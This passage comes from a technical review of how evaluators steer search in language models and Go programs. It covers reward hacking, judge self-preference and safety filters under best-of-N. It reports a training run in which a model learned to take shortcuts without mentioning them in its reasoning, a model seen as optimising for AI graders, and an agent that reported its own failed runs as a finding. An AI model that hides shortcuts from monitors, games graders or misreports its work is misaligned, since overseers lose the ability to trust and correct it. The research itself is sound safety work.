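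Ordinary tree search did worse than best-of-N in this setting. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations per prompt, best-of-N reduced the attack's success rate to about 50%, beam search to about 70%, and Monte Carlo tree search to about 80%. The tree searches ran the evaluator on each candidate continuation, while best-of-N ran it once per complete answer. Having beam search explore four candidates per step instead of two lowered the success rate from 78% to 56%, but raised the number of operations from 122 trillion to 320 trillion.

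SAFFRON-1 reduces the number of evaluator runs by scoring every possible next token in a single run. A normal process reward model gives one score for the text so far, so comparing 50 possible next tokens takes 50 runs. Qiu and colleagues trained SAFFRON-1's evaluator to imitate Llama Guard, using 4 million of Llama Guard's scores for partial texts. Most of its predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's on a scale from −10 to 10. Its scores for tokens that never appeared in the training data are unreliable, so the search excludes those tokens.

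The table gives the attack's success rate on two sets of harmful prompts, with the same computing budget for every defence.

| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 trillion operations to lower the success rate to about 40%, while the best alternative needed about 190 trillion. Keeping more partial answers lowered the rate further, to 33.6% when 64 were kept.

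The language model was the same in all of these runs, so the search and its safety evaluator account for the whole drop. This comes close to the replacement test and shows that an evaluator can steer a search away from harmful answers that the policy would usually give. The policy still limits the result, because the search considers only tokens that pass a top-p cut-off, and a harmful opening may make a refusal too unlikely to pass. This may be one reason a third of the attacks still succeeded.

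The model wrote at most 32 tokens after the forced opening, so the tests don't show whether it would return to the plan after starting to refuse. The evaluator scores only safety, and Qiu and colleagues used selected examples rather than a benchmark to check whether the answers were still useful. They add that the defence works only for models that users can't run themselves, since anyone with a copy of the model can leave out the search.

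### Borrowing a small model's preferences

In *W2S-AlignTree*, Ding, Wang and colleagues build an evaluator from two versions of a small language model, one before and one after training on preferences. A text's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. A continuation whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.3 scores ln 30, or 3.4, and one whose probability fell from 0.05 to 0.001 scores −3.9.

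A larger, frozen model proposes the continuations. Ding and colleagues define the goal at each step as the logarithm of the larger model's probability plus the small pair's score. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the larger model's probability by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities. The formula for selection odds also multiplies one factor from the proposer by one from the evaluator.

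The small model's training determines what this evaluator favours. If the model learned to refuse harmful requests, refusals will tend to score well, and if it learned to write positive film reviews, the search will favour positive reviews. Ding and colleagues tested the method on positive sentiment, summaries and following instructions, but not on harmful requests. In summarisation, a pair of small GPT-2 models raised Llama3-8B's score on a separate reward model from 1.89 to 2.19.

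How the search passes scores up the tree had a large effect. With the same evaluator, the summarisation score was 2.18 when each step took the highest score below it and 1.46 when it took the average. The search method also mattered when a different small pair guided Llama3-8B in following instructions. Best-of-N lowered the outside reward model's score from −0.68 to −1.28, while the tree search raised it to −0.10. So the small pair's preferences only partly matched the outside reward model's, and whether following them helped depended on the search.

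The main text gives no figures for how much compute the method uses. The method avoids retraining the large model, but both small models must process every candidate, and the large model must write many continuations that the search discards.

### When the evaluator reads the reasoning

An evaluator that scores written reasoning can penalise a shortcut only if the text reveals it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and no production model came out of it.

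During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

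If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as the features associated with them, every 100 shortcuts at the start (89 mentioned in the reasoning and 11 unmentioned) would become 126 at the end (80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned). Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, even though the total rose and the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

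This result is about training, and a search with a fixed policy would behave differently. If an evaluator rejected 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and none of the others, about 20 of the same 100 would survive. But the reasoning wouldn't mention 11 of those 20, so the remaining shortcuts would be harder to find by reading it. If developers then trained the policy on the surviving answers, it would learn from a set in which most of the shortcuts were unmentioned. Google gives the training run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

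### How well models judge without an exact check

When candidates can't be checked exactly, a language model often has to judge them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models do this on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance.

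*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun of the test in which newer models did no better. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The test measures whether a model can recognise good research, which is a different skill from recognising a harmful answer, so it doesn't measure how reliable the safety judges in STAIR or SAFFRON-1 are.

A proposer that is good at pleasing graders makes judging harder. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, flawed answers from such a model would pass more often, raising the ratio in the odds formula.

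A judge that agrees with experts 60% of the time adds little to a search. Suppose half of a model's proposals are good, and the system draws two and keeps the one the judge picks. A perfect judge would raise the share of good proposals from 50% to 75%. If the judge is right in 60% of the pairs that contain one good and one bad proposal, the share rises only to 55%. If it is right in 45% of those pairs, the share falls to 47.5%, worse than choosing at random.

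## Is the evaluator independent of the policy it judges?

A policy and its evaluator are often related, so replacing one component at a time works less well than it would if they were separate. A value estimate predicts the results of a particular policy, and a language model's evaluator is often the proposer with a different prompt, or a retrained copy of it. Changing the policy may therefore change the evaluator too.

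### A value belongs to a policy

Silver and colleagues define the value of a position s under a policy p as

vᵖ(s) = E[z | the game continues from s and both players use p].

Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and E is the average over all the ways the game could continue. The optimal value, v*, is the result under perfect play and depends only on the rules. AlphaGo's value network instead estimates vᵖ for the self-play policy.

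Suppose a player can choose between a sharp move and a quiet move. The sharp move wins if the player then finds five exact moves in a row, and loses otherwise. The quiet move leads to a game that the player wins 55% of the time. A strong player finds each exact move with probability 0.98, and a weak player with probability 0.6.

| | Strong player | Weak player |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning after the sharp move | 90% | 8% |
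| Value of the sharp move | 0.81 | −0.84 |
| Value of the quiet move | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The position after the sharp move is close to won for a strong player and close to lost for a weak one, and both values are correct. But a value network trained on the weak player's games would push the strong player's search towards the quiet move.

Searching deeper can correct this. The weak player's value for the sharp line rises from −0.84 with five exact moves to go to −0.28 with two, 0.20 with one and 1 at the end. A search will find the win if it follows the line far enough, but the priors and early evaluations may keep it from going that deep.

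Process reward models that predict whether a step will lead to a correct answer also depend on the policy whose attempts they were trained on. Suppose a step leaves an integral that a large model solves 90% of the time and a small model solves 10% of the time. An evaluator trained on the small model's attempts would score the step at 0.1, and the search might discard it even if the large model would be the one finishing the solution.

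### Two policies in two roles

The imitation network supplied better priors for AlphaGo's search than the stronger self-play network did. Silver and colleagues also derived a value network from each policy, and the one from the self-play policy worked better. They don't give win rates for either comparison.

Their explanation for why the imitation network supplies better priors than the self-play network is that human players' choices are more diverse. Some of their other results support this indirectly. They tested three imitation networks that received less information about the board but ran at the same speed as the match network. Without search, these networks won 25%, 30% and 38% of games against the match network. When the same networks supplied the priors for AlphaGo's search, they won 15%, 34% and 40%. So the imitation networks that played better also supplied better priors. The self-play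 network broke this pattern by playing better than the match network but supplying worse priors. Speed can't be the reason, because the two networks have the same structure. A more direct test of the diversity explanation would be to flatten the self-play policy's probabilities and see whether its priors improved.

The two roles require different qualities in a policy. A prior can be wrong about which move is best, as long as it gives the best move enough probability for the search to try it. A value estimate should predict the result under good play, so it helps if the policy behind it plays well, even if that policy puts most of its probability on a few moves.

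The value network still depended heavily on the imitation policy. The self-play policy started with the imitation policy's weights, and the imitation policy also chose the early moves in the games that supplied the value network's training positions. The value network also influenced the self-play policy. In a second round of training, that policy learned from the difference between each game's result and the value network's prediction, which made it slightly stronger.

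### Combining evaluators and sharing a network

A rollout also estimates value relative to a policy, the rollout policy. On positions from human games, the value network predicted the winner more accurately than the average of 100 such rollouts. A single evaluation by the network was nearly as accurate as 100 rollouts with the self-play policy and took 1/15,000 of the computation.

The version of AlphaGo that used only rollouts beat the version that used only the value network in 61% of games. The version that gave both equal weight beat the rollout version in 95% of games and the value-network version in 99%. Silver and colleagues conclude that the two evaluators complement each other, because the value network approximates the results of strong play and rollouts give exact results for weak play.

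A second evaluator helps more when its errors are less correlated with the first's. Averaging two estimates that each have a typical error of 0.3 reduces the typical error to 0.21 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.29 if the correlation is 0.9.

AlphaGo's rollouts weren't fully independent of the search either. As a simulation moved down the tree, the program stored the most probable moves with the local patterns of stones around them. When a rollout reached a matching pattern, it usually played the stored move.

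AlphaGo Zero's single network ties the priors and the values together even more closely. In the comparison of network designs described earlier, Silver and colleagues found that merging the policy and value networks made move predictions slightly less accurate but reduced the error of the value estimates. They attribute the large gain in strength partly to saved computation, but more to the network having to learn features that serve both purposes. But if the shared layers miss an important pattern, both the priors and the values may be wrong about it. Researchers can still test the two roles separately by taking the priors from one trained network and the values from another, but retraining the shared network changes both.

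### What reward models inherit

A reward model is usually a language model, called the base model, that has been trained further on comparisons between responses. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the base model's preferences survive this training. They had ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, score one-word answers to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions asked for the worst thing instead.

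Psychologists have compiled lists of words related to agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and to communion, such as "love" and "family". When the question asked for the greatest thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The Gemma models' ten top-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

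The difference was present in the base models' word probabilities both before and after they were trained to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues also compared instruction-trained Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, using a score based on the difference between their log probabilities. In all 21 pairings, Llama gave more weight to "Freedom" relative to "Love" than Gemma did, and the gap generally grew with model size.

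To rule out differences in training data, they trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even 100,000 didn't close the gap between reward models built on the Qwen family and those built on Llama or Gemma. Another team's pair of reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

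Christian and colleagues measured the reward models' scores for single words and didn't run a search with them, but the odds formula from the previous section shows what could happen in one. Suppose a proposer favours one kind of answer over another by 3 to 1. An evaluator that passes both kinds equally often leaves the favoured kind's share at 75%. If the evaluator comes from the same family as the proposer and passes the favoured kind three times as often, the share rises to 90%. An evaluator with the opposite preference would reduce it to 50%. A shared preference therefore makes the search amplify the proposer's bias, and readers could easily attribute that bias to the evaluator alone when both components inherited it.

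### Do models prefer their own work?

When the evaluator is a prompted language model, it may also favour text it wrote. In early experiments described in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, models scored news summaries from 1 to 5. If GPT-4 gave its own summary a 3 and another model's summary a 2, the other summary's normalised score was 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. GPT-4 was much better at recognising its own summaries than two weaker models were at recognising theirs.

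A model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own responses with reference judgements of their quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still isn't enough, because a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the judge votes for its own bad answer more often than for the third model's, the excess is self-preference.

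Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the bias measured by earlier methods remained after this correction. The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
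| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The percentages are average probabilities of voting for the answer. A negative excess means the judge was more likely to vote for the other model's bad answer than for its own. Larger models often had more remaining bias, and asking judges to reason before voting didn't reliably reduce it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

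When the same model writes and judges every candidate in a search, the part of the bias that Roytburg and colleagues removed may matter more than the part that remained. The model's general preference for its own work raises all the scores but doesn't necessarily change their order. The larger problem is that the model judges badly on the questions it tends to get wrong, which are the ones where the search most needs a good evaluator.

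Self-preference matters more when a system has to choose between work from different sources, such as a model's draft and a human's. The human draft may well be better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. If a model chose its own weaker draft over the human's, the system would discard the better work. The model might have favoured its own draft, or it might have failed to detect what made the human's better. One way to find out would be to replace the model's draft with equally weak work from another model, as Roytburg and colleagues did.

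### Shared dispositions and shared blind spots

A shared origin can be useful if the policy has good dispositions. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared language models trained to have different characters and found that a judge's character shifted its scores for identical stories. The judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. So a model that has learned to avoid deception when proposing steps might also give deceptive steps lower scores when judging them, as long as the prompt doesn't tell it to consider only success.

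Reward models are less certain to inherit such a disposition. If developers build one from the pretrained model, it can't inherit anything the proposer learned later in safety training. Even if they start from the safety-trained model, the disposition may fade as the reward model learns from new comparisons. Christian and colleagues found that an inherited preference weakened with more data, and a good disposition could weaken too if the comparisons don't reward it. They tested preferences for agency and communion words, not honesty or refusal of harmful requests, so how long those would last is unknown.

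Sharing an origin is most harmful when the proposer's mistakes come from gaps or errors in what it has learned. A model that miscopies a digit by chance may well detect the error when it rereads the solution, but one that has learned a false theorem will probably judge the proof correct both times. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes what may be a case of this. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

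Suppose a proposer writes 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the evaluator accepts all the right ones. If it catches 90% of the wrong ones, 2 get through, and 2.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. But suppose half of the wrong answers come from a systematic error that the evaluator also makes, and it catches none of those and 90% of the rest. Then 11 wrong answers get through, or 12% of those accepted. A developer who tested the evaluator only on mistakes from a model that doesn't make that error could still measure a 90% catch rate and expect only 2.4% of accepted answers to be wrong.

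## Does more search correct a wrong evaluator or exploit it?

More search can either correct a wrong evaluator or exploit its errors. Looking further ahead corrects a mistake if the search reaches states with an exact score, such as a finished game of Go. But a larger search also compares more options, and when their scores are noisy, each extra option makes it more likely that the highest score is an overestimate.

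### The highest of many noisy scores

Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and the evaluator's score for each has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No single score is biased, but the search takes the option with the highest score, and that score averages 0.85. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The choice does no harm here, since the options are equally good, but anyone who trusts the winning score will, on average, overestimate what the option is worth.

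In most searches, the options also differ in true value. The last two columns of the table are for true values that vary as much as the errors, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Options compared | Winner's score if all are worth 0 | Winner's score if true values vary | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
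| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between the winner's score and its true value keeps growing, but its true value also keeps rising. In a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

So random overestimates make a search overconfident without making its choices worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this for the case in the table, where true values and errors are independent and both follow a bell curve. More search can lower the true quality of the result only if the errors are of a different kind, for example if they are larger for bad options than for good ones, or if very large errors are fairly common.

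### When looking ahead helps

The search averages an exact result with the estimates it has already collected, so the result corrects an action value only gradually. Suppose the value network gives 0.8 to a lost position and to every later position on the way to the loss. Only simulations that reach the end of the line return −1. If the best alternative is worth 0.1, the action value drops below it only when 39% of the simulations have reached the end. The search must first find the opponent's winning line, which takes more simulations if the line is long or its moves have low priors.

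If the search never reaches an exact score, looking ahead can make its judgement worse. Suppose a player has ten legal moves and all of them lose. An evaluator that is wrong 10% of the time has a 10% chance of misjudging the current position. If the program instead evaluates the ten resulting positions and takes the best score, a single mistake makes the current position look won. This happens 65% of the time if the mistakes are independent, but only 10% of the time if the ten positions are so alike that the evaluator is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them.

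In the 1980s, researchers found that deeper search can lead to worse moves in some artificial games. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reports that Nau and colleagues later concluded that this effect is strongest when positions have many possible moves, nearby positions differ a lot in value, and the evaluator gives only a few distinct scores. They found it in parts of chess and in some versions of Kalah, but it isn't widespread in real games, and deeper search was a main reason for Deep Blue's success.

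### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak opponent

The best measurements of how far search can correct an evaluator come from attacks on KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights.

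The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing that KataGo's own training had used. With only 8 visits per move, KataGo reduced this to 15%. (The attacker won 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search, and not only its policy.)

Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained a second attacker, which used about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring. Amateurs can beat this attacker easily because it plays Go badly in every other respect. But KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. AlphaGo's value network was similarly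 slow to lower its estimate after Lee Sedol's move 78.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

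| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | no search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo with more such training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
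| KataGo with more such training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search corrected KataGo's evaluator in this case, but very slowly. The 2022 version is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Raising that to 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as much search, lowered the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%, and a single move then takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The figures for 1 million and 10 million visits come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. But the overall decline is clear, and Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo's evaluations of the decisive positions were more accurate with more search.

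More search worked much better against some other attacks. One attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another made KataGo give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits, but also did worse against larger searches. The attackers' training may partly explain the difference. Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's budget in stages, up to 131,072 visits, so their attacker had to look for mistakes that a large search doesn't fix.

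The defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on. After KataGo's developers added the ring positions, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a version with only 32 visits. But further training gave the attacker a slightly different ring that worked again. To human players the variants look almost the same and are equally easy to defend against. (The win rates for the different defences don't rank them, because each faced a different attacker.)

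The vision transformer results suggest that the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent who exploits these positions.

These experiments don't separate the value estimate from the priors. Both come from the same network, and without search KataGo's policy lost every game to the ring attack. The estimates of over 99% show that the evaluations were badly wrong, but low priors for the capturing moves may also have kept the search from correcting them.

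### Best-of-N against a reward model

A Go search that goes deep enough reaches the capture, and the score then comes from the rules instead of the evaluator. Best-of-N with a reward model never gets this correction.

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as N grows. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then picked the best of N answers with a small model and scored the picks with the large one. As N grew, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

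They describe the curve with a simple formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the system's answers and the policy's, which for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The true score, relative to a single sample, is then

d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level when d is twice as large, which means four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 32 samples, for example, the formula would put the return to the starting level at about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still fitted.

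Larger reward models gave higher true scores, and so did reward models trained on more comparisons. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one improved the answers overall, and selection then improved them less. But the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between it and the reward model's score was nearly the same. So the evaluator largely determined how far selection could go before it did harm, and the size of the policy made little difference. The models were from the GPT-3 family, and the "true" scores themselves came from a reward model.

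Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much the evaluator's training data helps. In their theoretical model, the best possible gain in true reward grows as

√min(K, log M),

where K is the KL divergence from the policy and M is the number of comparisons that the evaluator learned from. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further selection has no more information to use. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. As they increased M from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward closely followed the square root of log M. That quantity rises by only 40% over this range, although the data grew 500-fold. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

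### Where the turning point comes from

A reward model can be right about most answers and still cause a decline, if its mistakes are among the answers it scores highest. Suppose true quality matches the reward model's ranking for the bottom 95% of answers, rising from 0 to 0.95. In the top 5%, it falls steadily from 0.95 to 0, because those answers got their high scores by exploiting the reward model's flaws. Best-of-N then returns answers with these average qualities:

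| N | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

With six samples, the best one usually comes from the range where the ranking is right, but with 100, it almost always comes from the top 5%.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that true quality can change direction at most once as N grows. It could therefore always improve, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or always decline. Their theorem covers selection methods, including best-of-N, in which a stronger setting always shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers, in a precisely defined sense. It also requires true quality to have upper and lower limits.

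The theorem is too broad as stated. Let u be an answer's rank under the reward model, from 0 to 1, and let its true quality be u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. This satisfies all the theorem's conditions, but the average quality under best-of-N is 0.55 at N = 4, 0.45 at N = 25 and 0.58 at N = 100, so it changes direction twice. The proof counts the sign changes of a function that depends on N, which the result it relies on doesn't allow. The conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the reward model's score rises, as in the table above. That assumption may often be reasonable, but a developer who sees quality fall at N = 25 can't be sure it will keep falling.

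In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt with a small language model and altered the scores so that, among the top-ranked answers, a higher score meant lower quality. As the number of samples grew, true quality rose and then fell, as predicted. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, a softer selection rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers did about 10% better than best-of-N from roughly 50 samples on.

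In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. They applied these models to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Some of the small models produced the rise and fall. Where a small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best choice was not to select at all. Their method for finding the best N requires true quality scores for a sample of answers, so a developer needs a better evaluator to calibrate against, even if it is too expensive for everyday use.

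### A safety filter followed by a ranking

Many systems use two evaluators, a safety filter that rejects answers it classifies as unsafe and a reward model that ranks the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse how the errors of the two combine. The filter lets through a few unsafe answers, which they call contamination, and the reward model may then rank those answers above the safe ones, which they call amplification. They use the term safety hacking for cases where the system then returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

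The main theorem compares how many safe and unsafe answers get very high reward scores. For any score threshold, if at least one unsafe answer that passed the filter scores above it and no safe one does, the system must return an unsafe answer. The chance of safety hacking is therefore at least the chance of this happening. If the threshold can rise with N so that the expected number of safe answers above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones that passed grows without limit, the chance of safety hacking approaches 100%. This happens when very high scores are sufficiently more common among the unsafe answers that passed than among the safe ones.

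In the simplest case, 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever it draws at least one of these. With N samples, the probability of returning an unsafe answer is at least 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500.

The filter's average accuracy doesn't predict this. Suppose only 1 sample in 10,000 is unsafe, and the filter wrongly passes it but is right about all the others. The reward model also makes only one error, which is to score the unsafe answer slightly above the safe ones. Both evaluators would do almost perfectly in an ordinary test. Yet the system returns the unsafe answer 63% of the time with 10,000 samples and 95% of the time with 30,000, because average accuracy counts every sample equally while best-of-N returns only the highest-ranked one. The size of the reward model's error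 hardly matters, since the unsafe answer can outscore the safe ones by any margin and still be returned.

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the role of the ranking with a simulation. Of all sampled answers, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60%. The safe answers that pass have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's scores for safe answers have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the simulation varies the size of the errors for unsafe ones.

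| Standard deviation of errors on unsafe answers | Unsafe answers returned at N = 8,192 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 69.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.96% |

The filter and the samples are the same in all three rows. Choosing at random among the answers that pass would return an unsafe one about 2.5% of the time. With equal errors, more samples reduce that rate to zero, because the safe answers are better and the ranking mostly reflects this. With large errors on the unsafe answers, the same increase makes an unsafe result almost certain.

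### What happened with real models

In their experiment with language models, Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3 8B and ranked those that passed with a reward model called Beaver. They used a separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, to judge which answers were really unsafe.

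The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample per prompt to 13.4% with 256. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same answers, filter decisions and safety labels. This time the unsafe share fell from 9.1% to 6.8%.

An unsafe answer can win because no safe answer passed the filter, or because it outscored the safe ones that did. At 256 samples, the lack of a safe alternative accounted for 1.6 percentage points with either reward model, Beaver or Skywork. Unsafe answers that outscored safe ones accounted for 11.7 points with Beaver and 5.3 with Skywork. Beaver gave very high scores to unsafe answers more often than to safe ones, while Skywork gave them more often to safe answers.

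This is a replacement test of the kind described at the start, and it shows that the ranking steers the outcome. The policy determines how often a bad option appears. The evaluator determines whether more search makes that option more likely to be chosen, so a better ranking can reverse the effect. Wachi and colleagues didn't vary the policy, but the 1% example shows that a safer one would delay the problem. Halving the share of unsafe answers to 0.5% raises the number of samples needed for a 63% chance of an unsafe result from about 100 to about 200.

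The rise with Beaver is modest, and some of it may come from a change in which prompts are counted. The percentages leave out prompts for which no answer passed the filter, and fewer prompts are left out at 256 samples than at one. The added prompts may be ones where the model rarely gives a safe answer. The comparison between Beaver and Skywork avoids this problem because both ranked the same answers. With a different filter, ShieldGemma, the share of unsafe answers under Beaver rose only from 12.1% to 14.8%, which Wachi and colleagues treat as supporting evidence rather than a separate result. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the "unsafe" answers may have been harmless.

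Wachi and colleagues also tested a method that limits how strongly the ranking can favour a few answers. It caps the reward scores and then draws one of the passing answers at random, giving higher-scoring answers a better chance. A setting, β, controls how evenly it spreads the probability. If a share κ of the passing answers is unsafe and the capped scores span a range R, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most

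κ + √((R/β) × κ × (1 − κ)),

however many samples the system draws. In the simulation, with κ = 2.5%, R = 4 and β = 1, this limit is 34%. The measured rate was far lower, between 1.5% and 2.4%, but with β = 0.02, which allows much more aggressive selection, it reached 15% at 8,192 samples.

The method can't remove unsafe answers that the filter lets through, and it also makes a good ranking less effective. With Skywork and 256 samples, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection. Whether holding selection close to the policy helps therefore depends on how well the evaluator ranks the answers it scores highest, which is also where developers have the fewest examples to check.

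The theorems assume that the system draws its samples independently and ranks them once, so they don't cover beam search or Monte Carlo tree search, where early scores affect what the model writes next. Wachi and colleagues think this feedback could amplify a filter's errors more, but they didn't test it. Larger budgets can hurt tree search too, since AlphaZero-style search became less accurate on GSM8K as its budget grew. A different selection rule stopped that decline with the same value network.

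## Can a search be kept close to its policy, and at what cost?

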